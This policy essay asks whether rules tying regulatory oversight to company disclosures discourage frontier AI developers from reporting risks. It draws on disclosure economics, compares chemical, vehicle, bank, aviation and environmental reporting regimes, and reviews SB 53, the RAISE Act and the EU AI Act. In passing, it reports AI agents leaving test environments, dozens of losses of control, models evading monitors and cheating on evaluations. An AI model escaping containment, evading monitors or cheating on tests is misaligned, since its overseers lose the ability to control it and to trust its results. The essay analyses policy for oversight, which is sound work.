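*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move their company's share price. In Dye's model, outsiders can't tell whether a quiet manager is hiding something or has nothing to release.

We can add this uncertainty to the example with two more developers that haven't tested their models and can't prove that they haven't. Their models are at level 3 on average. The developers at levels 1, 2 and 3 still publish, while those at levels 4 and 5 stay silent along with the two that haven't tested. The silent group's average is therefore 3.75, so the regulator underestimates the risk of the two most dangerous models and overestimates that of the two untested ones. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) write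 that companies with bad results can "ride on the coattails" of those that never tested.

How suspicious a company's silence looks depends on the subject. OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish cyber and biological test results for the models they release, so a system card that suddenly left them out would look suspicious. Outsiders know much less about which internal models a company has tested, or whether it has noticed its agents leaving a test environment, so silence on those subjects could easily be innocent.

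Safety is also harder to prove than in the example, where the safest company starts the process by showing that it is safe. Developers can't easily prove that a model lacks an ability, so none may be able to show that it belongs at level 1, and the process may never start.

People tend to trust silence too much, even when they know the other side has conclusive proof it could show. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015), 324 people played a game in which a sender drew a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay quiet, but not lie. The sender earned more if the receiver guessed a high number, while the receiver earned more for an accurate guess. About 95% of senders with a 4 or 5 revealed it, but most of those with a 2 hid it. Hiding a 2 earned more than revealing it, because receivers guessed too high when the sender stayed quiet.

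Over 45 rounds, participants' behaviour reached full unravelling only in the version where they learned the true number after every round. General statistics about how often people disclosed, provided late in the game, weren't enough. An AI regulator would be more like the players who got no feedback, since it may never find out what a silent company knew. Officials have more time and expertise than laboratory players, so they may be more sceptical, but they would have few chances to check their guesses.

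### The price of reporting

In these models, the only penalty for bad news is that other people think worse of the company. A trigger adds oversight, which may take up staff time and cause delays and lost sales. Let *C* be the cost of that oversight to the company, *p* the probability that officials discover a concealed finding, and *F* the added penalty for concealing it.

A company that reports pays *C*. A company that conceals the finding expects to pay *p*(*C* + *F*), because officials who find out will impose both the oversight and the penalty. It therefore reports when

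*p*(*C* + *F*) > *C*, which means *F* > *C*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

Suppose oversight would cost a developer $200 million, whether it reports a finding or is caught concealing it. For reporting to be cheaper on average, the added penalty for concealment must exceed $800 million if officials discover one concealed finding in five, or $200 million if they discover one in two. California's SB 53 caps its fines at $1 million per violation. If one such fine were the only penalty, reporting would be cheaper only if officials discovered more than 99.5% of concealed findings.

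The necessary penalty falls quickly if reporting has milder consequences. The costs in this table are illustrative.

| What a report brings | Cost to the company | Penalty needed if officials discover 1 in 5 | 1 in 2 | 9 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions | $1 million | $4 million | $1 million | $0.1 million |
| An inspection and a delayed release | $200 million | $800 million | $200 million | $22 million |
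| A halt | $500 million | $2 billion | $500 million | $56 million |

An $800 million penalty would equal only about four and a half days of Anthropic's revenue at the rate reported in August. The bigger difficulty may be political, because legislators would have to approve penalties hundreds of times larger than California's.

The fine is also only part of *F*. A company caught hiding a danger could face lawsuits, lose government contracts and find that nobody believes its next system card. But concealment also delays oversight. A developer that officials catch after a year has sold the model in the meantime, so it may prefer late oversight even at the same nominal cost.

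The chance of discovery also varies a great deal. Hugging Face noticed the July attack itself, so OpenAI had little chance of hiding it. A worrying test result on a model that never leaves the company has no outside victim, and officials might learn of it only from an employee. A single penalty for all concealment would therefore be too low to deter companies from hiding test results, or higher than necessary for public incidents.

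### What companies gain by speaking

The inequality leaves out what AI developers gain from disclosure. A warning about a powerful model can attract customers who want that power. A reputation for candour may help a company recruit researchers who worry about safety and may lead legislators to take its advice more seriously. If these gains are worth *B*, the company reports when *p*(*C* + *F*) is greater than *C* − *B*.

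If oversight costs a company $200 million and officials discover one concealment in five, a $100 million benefit from disclosing lowers the penalty needed to deter concealment from $800 million to $300 million. If the benefit exceeds $160 million, the company discloses even without a penalty. This could help explain why OpenAI and Anthropic have published alarming findings that no law required them to publish.

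But outsiders can't observe *B*, and it may vary from one finding to the next. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) models companies whose costs or benefits from disclosure are private and unpredictable, and shows that uncertainty about those costs can lead companies to disclose unfavourable news systematically, which simpler models don't predict. A regulator that sees a developer publish bad news therefore can't assume that the developer has published all of it. The developer may have published only the findings that it benefited greatly from disclosing.

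Customers pay for capability, not for admissions of failure, so without strong penalties, a rule that tied oversight to disclosure would probably give officials plenty of reports about what models can do and fewer about what went wrong.

Companies also speak to several audiences at once. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) concludes that companies are safest saying nothing when they are unsure of their audience's preferences. A cyber result that pleases network defenders may alarm a regulator, and if the regulator's reaction is hard to predict, a cautious company may prefer not to disclose the result. A trigger with clearly stated consequences could therefore discourage disclosure less than one that left officials free to respond however they chose.

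### The choice not to look

A company can also avoid having to report bad news by not looking for it. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) found what they called a paradox: "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose."

When disclosure is voluntary and testing is easy, customers suspect that a silent seller got a bad result, so the seller might as well test and hope for a good one. But when the law requires sellers to disclose what they know, customers assume that a silent seller is obeying the law and has nothing to disclose. Sellers can then avoid testing without arousing suspicion.

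Suppose a test costs $2 million to run and has a 10% chance of finding a dangerous capability. The developer would have to report that finding, and the resulting oversight would cost it $200 million. This adds $20 million to the test's expected cost, for a total of $22 million. A developer willing to pay $2 million for the information might not pay $22 million.

Stiffer penalties for concealment make this problem worse because they raise the expected cost of running a test. If there were no penalty and officials discovered one concealment in five, a developer that hid a bad result would expect oversight to cost it $40 million. A penalty high enough to make the developer report the result raises that cost to $200 million. With a one-in-ten chance of a bad result, the expected cost of oversight from running the test rises from $4 million to $20 million. A developer that never runs the test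 has nothing to conceal, so the penalty doesn't apply to it.

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, companies learn more about their products' risks when they are free to hide bad results. Some of what they learn is good news that helps customers choose a useful product. Voluntary disclosure is better for society than mandatory disclosure if this benefit outweighs the harm from hidden bad news. This is a weak argument against a trigger for AI, because a trigger is meant to bring bad news to officials, and a voluntary system lets companies hide it.

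The model also assumes that buyers bear the harm, so a company loses sales if buyers think its product is risky. But the victims of an AI cyberattack may never have bought the AI system used in it. When the harm falls on others, customers have less reason to demand tests, and market pressure does less to make up for a missing legal duty.

AI developers can't avoid every test that might produce unwelcome results. A company that sells a model for finding software flaws has to measure how well the model finds them. It could more easily skip a long study of whether novices can use the model to make a weapon, or an expensive search for ways the model evades its monitors. Those tests have less commercial use, and they would be riskier for the company if disclosing the results could trigger stronger oversight.

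A reporting duty therefore needs a testing duty too. Polinsky and Shavell write that requiring disclosure would be desirable if governments could perfectly control what companies investigate. They also explain why that control is imperfect. American rules require bicycle makers to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test fire resistance for 30 minutes but not how toxic the smoke is. An AI law could similarly require a test of a model's cyber capabilities without requiring the tools or time that would reveal what the model can do.

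DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, find that when sellers decide what information to provide, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate. Capability thresholds such as CB-2 similarly let a developer report that a model fell below the threshold without saying by how much. A testing duty that required developers to report the underlying scores would give officials more information than a pass/fail result.

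### Lower penalties for companies that report

A safe harbour reduces liability or penalties for a company that reports promptly and in full. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) set out much of the theory in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. In their model, someone who commits a harmful act pays *r* if they report it and *s* if they don't and officials catch them. They report if *r* is no greater than *ps*, where *p* is the probability of being caught. This is the same inequality as before, with *r* as the cost of oversight and *s* as that cost plus the added penalty.

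If a developer would pay $1 billion when caught and has a one-in-five chance of being caught, it will report as long as reporting costs no more than $200 million. If the chance is one in two, reporting can cost up to $500 million. The discount for reporting should therefore be largest when officials are least likely to find out for themselves. Kaplow and Shavell argue that a suspect who confesses before the police have any evidence deserves a much larger reduction in punishment than one who confesses after the police have gathered plenty. They thought real discounts were often too small to persuade people to come forward.

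When companies report their own violations in exchange for smaller penalties, officials spend less on investigations, and companies that dislike risk benefit from accepting a certain penalty instead of risking a larger one. Early reports can also limit the damage, as when a company reports a toxic spill in time for someone to contain it.

Waiving the whole penalty for reported incidents would go too far. Kaplow and Shavell set the penalty for those who report a harmful act equal to the penalty they would expect if they stayed silent, so that the option to report doesn't make the act more attractive. If a developer could lose control of its agents, report it and face no penalty, it would have less reason to secure its tests.

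A capability finding is different, since discovering that a model can write exploits isn't an offence and doesn't need to be deterred. But a government shouldn't waive the precautions that the finding makes necessary. If a developer reports a weak sandbox, the government can waive the fine but should still require the developer to strengthen the sandbox. Such precautions may cost a frontier developer far more than any fine.

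A safe harbour also can't get a company to disclose what it doesn't know. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of a business that doesn't realise it uses a regulated toxic chemical. OpenAI was in much the same position with its agents in June.

### Do heavier penalties bring more disclosure?

Heavier penalties don't always make it more attractive for a company to report the information it has, although the inequality suggests they do. A 2017 paper on financial disclosure by Dye found that larger damages awards can lead companies to disclose less. Buyers who expect compensation worry less about hidden bad news, so they pay more for the shares of a silent company, which makes silence more profitable.

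*Damages and Materiality* (Gietzmann and Ostaszewski, 2024) reaches a different conclusion by modelling a company over time. Its managers receive news at random moments between compulsory reports, and the longer they stay quiet, the more investors suspect bad news. Managers can be sparing, releasing only news above some cutoff, or candid, releasing everything. Higher damages raise the cutoff for sparing managers, as Dye found. But within a certain range, higher damages also lead managers to switch to candour, which increases disclosure overall. Managers switch earlier when the law sets a higher standard of materiality, meaning that news must be more serious before withholding it creates liability.

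Dye's result is a poor reason to avoid fines for AI developers, because it depends on compensating the people who relied on a company's silence. A fine paid to the state doesn't make customers or investors feel insured. The effect of time seems more relevant, since frontier developers release models every few months and face the same officials repeatedly. By analogy, a law that heavily penalised hiding a few serious matters might produce more candour than one that covered every minor fault. But Gietzmann and Ostaszewski model share prices and shareholder lawsuits, so a legislature can't use their work to decide how large an AI penalty should be.

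Another possibility is to punish broken promises. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, model a race in which careful developers spend more and move more slowly than careless ones. If carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, caution is better for the group in the model when the chance of disaster is above one in three. Below that level, speed is better for everyone, and punishing every risky choice holds back useful innovation. Han and colleagues find that developers do better if they can choose whether to commit to safety and face sanctions only for breaking the commitment.

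In this model, a disaster wipes out the careless developer's gains but doesn't hurt bystanders, so the model probably makes speed look more attractive than it is. Developers might also respond to such penalties by promising less in their safety frameworks, which they can rewrite.

### Does a trigger punish candour?

A trigger punishes candour when a company expects to pay less by hiding a risk than by disclosing it. An honest company pays the cost of oversight, *C*, while a dishonest one expects to pay *p*(*C* + *F*), where *p* is the chance of being caught and *F* is the fine. With fines like California's, critics are right that a trigger would punish candour for almost any oversight that costs much more than answering questions, unless the company gains enough from disclosing or fears other losses if it is exposed.

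Critics who expect companies to disclose less are right most often about disclosures that no law requires. If a voluntary statement such as OpenAI's admission about Astra's monitors could trigger an inspection but withholding it carried no penalty (*F* = 0), only the benefits of disclosure could persuade a company to publish. A trigger attached to required reports is less likely to discourage voluntary statements, though officials would still read them and might act on them.

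Officials could also reduce the advantage of silence by extending oversight to all developers with similar models when one of them reports a risk. Suppose that in the $200 million example there were an even chance that a rival's report would bring oversight to every comparable developer. A company that kept quiet would then have a 60% chance of facing oversight instead of 20%, and the penalty needed to make it report would fall from $800 million to $400 million. But a company might stay quiet to spare the whole industry from oversight, especially if its rivals did the same.

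Kaplow and Shavell suggest a different answer in a version of their model with several kinds of harmful act. Officials most often check people who report nothing, and don't check those who admit to the most serious act, because they have nothing worse to hide. AI regulators couldn't follow this completely, because they would inspect developers that report dangerous models to see whether the safeguards work, as well as to catch lies. But randomly inspecting developers that report no problems would make hidden problems more likely to be found, which would give developers less reason to hide them.

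The events of 2026 provide a little evidence about how companies react. OpenAI kept publishing unflattering findings after California subpoenaed it, although the state alleges that the company withheld details of other incidents. The state then quoted several of OpenAI's admissions in its lawsuit, and other developers' lawyers will have read the complaint before approving their next system cards.

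## What happened in other industries where company reports bring in regulators?

American companies in several industries have had to report dangers to regulators for decades, so there is some evidence on whether companies withhold information when reporting it can lead to regulatory action. The table gives the basic rules of five regimes. Banking is the only one in which officials must restrict a company once its reported figures fall low enough. The aviation and environmental regimes reduce penalties for those who report.

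| Regime | What the report covers | Deadline | What the regulator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Information suggesting that a chemical presents a substantial risk | "Immediately", read as within 30 days | Screens every notice; may then regulate |
| Automated vehicles | Crashes with the automation on or recently on | Five days for serious crashes; the middle of the next month for minor ones | May open a defect investigation |
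| Banking | Capital ratios | About 30 days after each quarter ends | Must impose restrictions, and normally close the weakest banks |
| Aviation | An individual's own mistake, or a hazard they noticed (voluntary) | Ten days to qualify for protection | Waives the penalty for an honest mistake |
| Environmental audits | A violation that the company found itself (voluntary) | 21 days to report, usually 60 to correct | May reduce or waive the punitive part of the fine |

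### Chemicals and DuPont's missing data

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act took effect in January 1977. Anyone who makes, processes or distributes a chemical must tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. The EPA explains in its answers to companies' questions that this duty is binding but the guidance on how to meet it is not.

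EPA received 25,222 initial notices of substantial risk between 1977 and mid-December 2025, according to *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*, its statement supporting renewal of the reporting requirement. The agency expects about 552 notices a year from 35 companies. Each notice takes a company about 50 hours to prepare and costs it about $5,000. The agency spends roughly seven hours on each.

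A notice doesn't oblige the EPA to regulate the chemical. Staff screen the notice, decide whether the chemical needs a closer look and refer some cases to other agencies. The data can later support a rule that requires tests or restricts the chemical. Many companies have told the EPA that they responded to the data themselves by warning workers, changing labels or stopping production.

Companies probably keep sending notices partly because a notice costs little and the first response is mild. But nobody knows how many required notices companies failed to send. Section 8(e) also covers only information a company already has, so a company can still choose not to look for more. Large and medium-sized companies send nearly all the notices, mainly because they can afford toxicity tests.

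DuPont's case shows how long a company can hold back a finding. *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order* (Nakayama, 2005), by the EPA's head of enforcement, set out the agency's case. DuPont had used PFOA, a long-lasting synthetic chemical, in connection with its Teflon products at a West Virginia plant since 1951. Company documents indicated that by 1981 DuPont had evidence from pregnant workers and their babies that PFOA crossed the human placenta. From 1987 it also knew that PFOA levels in the drinking water of nearby homes exceeded its own guideline for community exposure.

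The EPA learned of the 1981 data in March 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained the documents by suing DuPont. The agency had requested "known toxicological information" about PFOA in May 1997, while overseeing the plant's hazardous waste permit, but DuPont left the 1981 results out of its reply. By the time DuPont settled, researchers had found PFOA in the blood of 95% of Americans tested, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*.

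The law allowed a penalty for each day a company failed to report, which made the maximum for the 1981 data alone $183.8 million. In December 2005 DuPont settled all eight alleged violations for $10.25 million, plus $6.25 million for environmental projects, without admitting liability. EPA (2005) called the payment its largest civil administrative penalty under any federal environmental statute. The $10.25 million works out to about $1,400 for each day that DuPont kept the 1981 data from the agency.

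Nakayama explained the gap by pointing to two ways a court could have lowered the maximum penalty. A judge might have found that the omission didn't "directly disrupt" the EPA's work, which would have cut the maximum for the 1981 data to about $6.1 million. If the court had counted only the five years before the complaint, the maximum would have been $16.6 million.

An amnesty had weakened the EPA's case further. In 1991 the agency invited companies to audit their old files and settle past failures to report, and 123 companies had done so by 1996. Its notices and waivers left it unclear whether, while the programme was running, companies had to report contamination like that in the water near DuPont's plant. The judge wrote that she was having "great difficulty making sense" of the documents. The EPA agreed to seek penalties on that charge only for 1992 to 1996, although it had not received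 the water data until 2001.

Enforcement may have encouraged other companies to report. Nakayama wrote that section 8(e) notices and other useful submissions had increased significantly since the EPA filed its complaint in July 2004. He gave no figures and was defending the settlement, so this is only modest evidence.

### Automated vehicles and the Cruise collision

A crash is easier to define than a substantial risk. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, ordered 108 companies to report crashes involving self-driving vehicles or advanced driver assistance, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021).

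Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a serious crash is one in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For self-driving vehicles, a crash that requires a tow truck also counts. The order covers crashes in which the automation was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. The reporting period starts when a company hears of the crash from any source, even if it hasn't verified the facts, so investigating slowly doesn't delay the deadline. A company that fails to report fully or truthfully can face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

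Companies originally had one day to report the worst crashes. In its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, NHTSA explains that this deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency often took several days to follow up. Companies also tended to contact the agency directly about notable crashes. NHTSA therefore extended the deadline to five days in 2025.

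NHTSA may investigate after a report but doesn't have to. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates 9,574 submissions a year and says reports on driver-assistance systems have informed "numerous" investigations. Linking a recall to the reporting order is harder, because the agency also uses police reports, news coverage and drivers' complaints. Waymo is one of the clearer cases. NHTSA began investigating its robotaxis in May 2024 after they hit gates, chains and similar obstacles, and Waymo had reported some of those collisions under the order. A year later Waymo recalled about 1,200 vehicles over the problem, which it had already fixed with new software.

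Cruise, a self-driving car company owned mostly by General Motors, filed a misleading report on a much worse crash. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. Its sensors didn't detect her underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA on a video call without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a recording, but the part showing the dragging failed to play, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. Cruise sent NHTSA a copy of the video that day. But its written report, which had to describe events after the crash, omitted the dragging, and so did the follow-up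 on 11 October. NHTSA's *Consent Order* dates the first full account to 3 November.

SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024) reports that the agency found the omission by watching the video. Cruise paid the $1.5 million penalty and a $500,000 criminal fine, and agreed to report regularly on its operations, software and traffic violations for at least two years. It also reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them.

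Losing permission to operate did Cruise more immediate damage. California suspended its licence to run cars without drivers, and the company stopped driverless service nationwide. A month after the collision, it recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, according to Newsday. Because of Cruise's false report, NHTSA received a full written account a month late, but the cars still came off the road because a state regulator could act on its own.

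Some commenters asked NHTSA to require independent verification of the crash reports. The agency declined in May 2026, arguing that verification would add to companies' work and delay information it wants while the evidence is fresh. It compares the reports with other sources and investigates further where necessary. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* (2025) objected that the amended order did little about companies that under-report. NHTSA's approach is reasonable for serious crashes, which usually leave damaged vehicles, injured people and a police report, but it would work less well for events that only the company can see.

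### Bank capital and the banks' own models

Banks report figures, such as their capital, rather than events. Capital is roughly what a bank's owners would have left if the bank paid all its debts, and it absorbs losses before depositors or the government's insurance fund have to. Regulators in the 1980s often put off closing failing banks, which made the eventual losses larger. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, a set of steps that regulators must take as a bank's capital falls.

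One of the main measures is capital divided by risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. A bank below 8% must submit a plan to restore its capital, and the law limits its growth. Below 6%, regulators must take at least one harsher step, such as making the bank sell shares or replace its managers. If a bank's tangible equity falls to 2% of total assets, regulators must normally put it under outside control within 90 days. They can also treat a bank they find unsafe as if it were in a lower category, so the automatic rule sets a minimum response that regulators can choose to exceed.

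The rule seems to have made banks more careful at first. *The Impact of FDICIA and Prompt Corrective Action on Bank Capital and Risk* (Aggarwal and Jacques, 2001) found that American banks raised their capital ratios after the law passed without taking on more credit risk to compensate.

Prompt corrective action, which requires regulators to step in when a bank's capital falls too low, worked less well in the financial crisis. *Modified Prompt Corrective Action Framework Would Improve Effectiveness* (Government Accountability Office, 2011) found that every bank that went through this process for lack of capital and then failed had cost the insurance fund money. Capital falls only after loans have gone bad, so the office recommended that regulators also consider earlier warning signs. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalised in its last report before it collapsed in March 2023.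 The rules had let it leave out losses on bonds it planned to hold until they matured, and those losses were almost as large as its equity.

A capital ratio can also mislead because of how a bank calculates it. Suppose a bank has $8 million of capital and $100 million of loans. If the loans count in full, its ratio is 8%. If the bank uses its own model to estimate that the loans are half as risky, they count as $50 million and the ratio becomes 16%, although the bank has no more capital.

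Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) studied this problem in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, published in the *Journal of Finance*. German banks began using their own models to set capital requirements in 2007, but they moved their loans over in stages. The researchers could therefore compare loans under the models with loans at the same bank that were still under the older, fixed weights.

Borrowers whose loans were under the models defaulted more often than the banks had predicted. In an earlier version of the paper, the gap was 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier than they had reported. Banks with more to gain understated the risk more. The financial crisis hit both groups of loans, so a general downturn doesn't easily explain the difference.

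The study concerns capital requirements in one country, and prompt corrective action is a separate American rule. But both rely on a ratio that a bank can improve by reporting less risk. American regulators limit this problem by also requiring the largest banks to meet a ratio calculated by a standard method, without the banks' own models, and a cruder ratio that ignores risk weights.

### Confidential reports in aviation

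In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976, NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over receiving the reports. Its analysts read each report and may telephone the person who sent it. They then remove names and other identifying details, and alert the FAA or others to the hazard.

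A pilot, controller or mechanic who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA may still record the violation. This protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. FAA rules also forbid using the reports themselves as evidence for a penalty, except in cases of accidents and crimes.

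NASA has collected around two million reports, many about events that hurt nobody and that officials would probably never have heard of otherwise. The reports are useful for finding a confusing procedure or a badly placed switch, but they can't be used to measure how often something happens, because people choose whether to report. A rise in reports may mean only that more people trust the system.

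Airlines have a similar arrangement with the FAA. If an airline reports an inadvertent violation before the FAA learns of it, stops it immediately and agrees on a lasting fix, the agency closes the case without a fine. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had not inspected 46 aircraft for cracks as required. An FAA supervisor let the planes keep flying, and they made another 1,451 flights before Southwest finished the inspections. The airline later found cracks in six of the planes.

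Southwest Airlines reported a violation to the FAA. The report was supposed to earn leniency only if the violation stopped, but an FAA supervisor who dealt with the airline regularly treated the report as if it had fixed the problem. FAA inspectors took the case to Congress. The agency proposed a $10.2 million penalty in 2008, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million the following year.

### Environmental self-audits

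The EPA has offered companies a similar exchange for most kinds of environmental violation since 1995. Under the 2000 version of its audit policy, a company that finds a violation through a systematic audit can avoid the entire punitive part of the fine if it reports the violation within 21 days, corrects the problem and meets several other conditions. If it found the violation in some other way, that part falls by 75%. The EPA can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rule. The policy excludes repeat violations, violations that caused serious actual harm, and violations that the law already required the company to monitor for.

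*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that the violations companies reported under the policy were typically minor compared with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement, and more likely to involve paperwork. A high number of self-reports may therefore be little evidence of whether officials are hearing about the worst problems.

In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action against them. Legal immunity for self-reported violations also made reporting more likely. Companies apparently responded to both the fear of discovery and the offer of leniency.

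Their next study, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), followed industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep a promise to police themselves when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to do so if they had promised under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor compliance record. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

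The two studies are consistent if close inspection makes an honest effort worthwhile, while a direct threat mainly leads companies to make promises meant to satisfy whoever threatened them. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that companies that reported voluntarily later improved their compliance and environmental performance. This suggests that regulators were justified in shifting inspections away from them. But the result may not hold for companies that are legally required to report.

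### What the more successful regimes share

In each of the three clearest failures, the missing facts came from outside the company's reporting staff. A lawyer's documents revealed DuPont's data, a video showed what Cruise had left out, and FAA inspectors exposed Southwest's flights. Short and Toffel also found that companies police themselves better when officials are watching. A reporting duty therefore seems to work best when regulators have other sources of information too.

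The better reporting systems also start with a fairly mild response. The EPA screens a notice, NHTSA decides whether to ask more questions, and NASA can't punish anyone. Leniency works less well when its conditions are vague, as with the chemical amnesty, or when officials don't enforce them, as with Southwest.

It also helps if the event that triggers a report is clearly defined. A carmaker can't easily dispute whether an airbag deployed, but a chemical company's lawyers can argue for years about what counts as a substantial risk. A clear definition isn't enough, however, if the company produces the measurement. German banks made their capital ratios look better than they should have, even though a capital ratio is a precise number.

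### How frontier AI differs

NHTSA's order now names 106 companies, while only a handful of American companies are at the AI frontier. With so few, NASA's method of removing names would often fail, because readers could guess which developer had an unusual accident with its agents. But a small industry is easier to watch. A regulator could read every report carefully and question each developer's competitors, and Short and Toffel's results suggest this would help.

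Automated vehicles crash often enough for NHTSA to look for patterns, but the AI disasters that governments most want to prevent may never have happened, so officials would have to learn from near misses. NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies, but that objection is weaker for AI. If each of the 80 or so losses of control that OpenAI admitted to California had taken 50 hours to write up, which is the EPA's estimate for a chemical notice, the total would be about 4,000 hours, or two people's work for a year.

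Risk is harder to measure in AI than in banking. Banks have accounting standards and years of data on defaults, so Behn and colleagues could check predictions against results. Nobody has a comparable record for a model's ability to help build a weapon. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored cheating. If a law tied restrictions to a developer's own test scores, those scores could drift downwards as the banks' estimates did, and it might take years for anyone to notice. A cruder measure, such as spending or training compute, could serve as a check, as the simpler ratios do for large banks.

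AI also changes faster than most of these regimes allow for. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three weeks after Mythos 5.1, so a developer with 30 days to report a danger in one model could have released the next before the report was due. The EPA hasn't updated its main guidance on section 8(e) for more than 20 years. NHTSA has amended its crash-reporting order three times since 2021 because it could do so without Congress. An AI regulator would probably need the same freedom, although NHTSA used it in 2025 to reduce what companies had to report.

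## What does the law already require developers to report?

California, New York and the European Union have laws that require frontier developers to report on risk. The two American laws mostly require companies to publish documents and report a few kinds of disaster. Under the EU's AI Act, officials can also examine a model and, if necessary, take it off the market.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its Code of Practice |
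|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have revenue above $500 million | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
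| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same | A summary of training data; under the Code, summaries of risk documents where needed |
| What goes to officials in confidence | Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use | The same | Incident reports, the full framework and a full report on each model |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | "Without undue delay"; two to 15 days under the Code |
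| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies in part to any developer that trains a model using more than a set amount of computing, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

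A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to describe, among other things, how the company sets capability thresholds, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and manages the risk that a model used internally will evade its controls. But according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no specific standards for these disclosures. A company has to explain how it chooses a threshold but can set it at any level.

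By the time it releases a model, the company must also publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report. Because the company can publish on the day of release, officials are not guaranteed time to read the report first. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe the redactions as fully as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

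Developers give the state less information in private. They send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office also receives and must review reports of "critical safety incidents". It may pass these on to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. The law doesn't give the office power to inspect developers or order them to change anything.

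The public can't request the reports, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an anonymised account of them each year, and it doesn't seem to have published one early. So nobody outside the state government and the companies can tell how many reports developers have sent, if any.

Only the attorney general can sue for the fines, which also apply to false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. At the rate reported in August, Anthropic takes in $1 million of revenue about every eight minutes. Every developer above the computing threshold has to report incidents, but the fines apply only to large developers, according to the full text of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A well-funded laboratory with little revenue could therefore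 ignore the reporting duty without risking this fine.

Employees can report more than their employers have to. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing these risks if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report before anyone is hurt, whereas the company's duty to report usually starts only after harm has occurred.

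Supporters of California's SB 53 see it mainly as a way to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), explains that acting too early could lock in bad policy, while acting too late could leave people exposed. SB 53 therefore relies on companies to design their own precautions and publish the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The report calls this a critical first step and says California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort through incident reports. It also recommends that the state strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

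The "trust" half of that description fits the text of SB 53 better than the "verify" half. The attorney general can sue over a false statement and employees can report concerns, but officials have no routine way to check whether a framework's claims are true. One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group now works at OpenAI.

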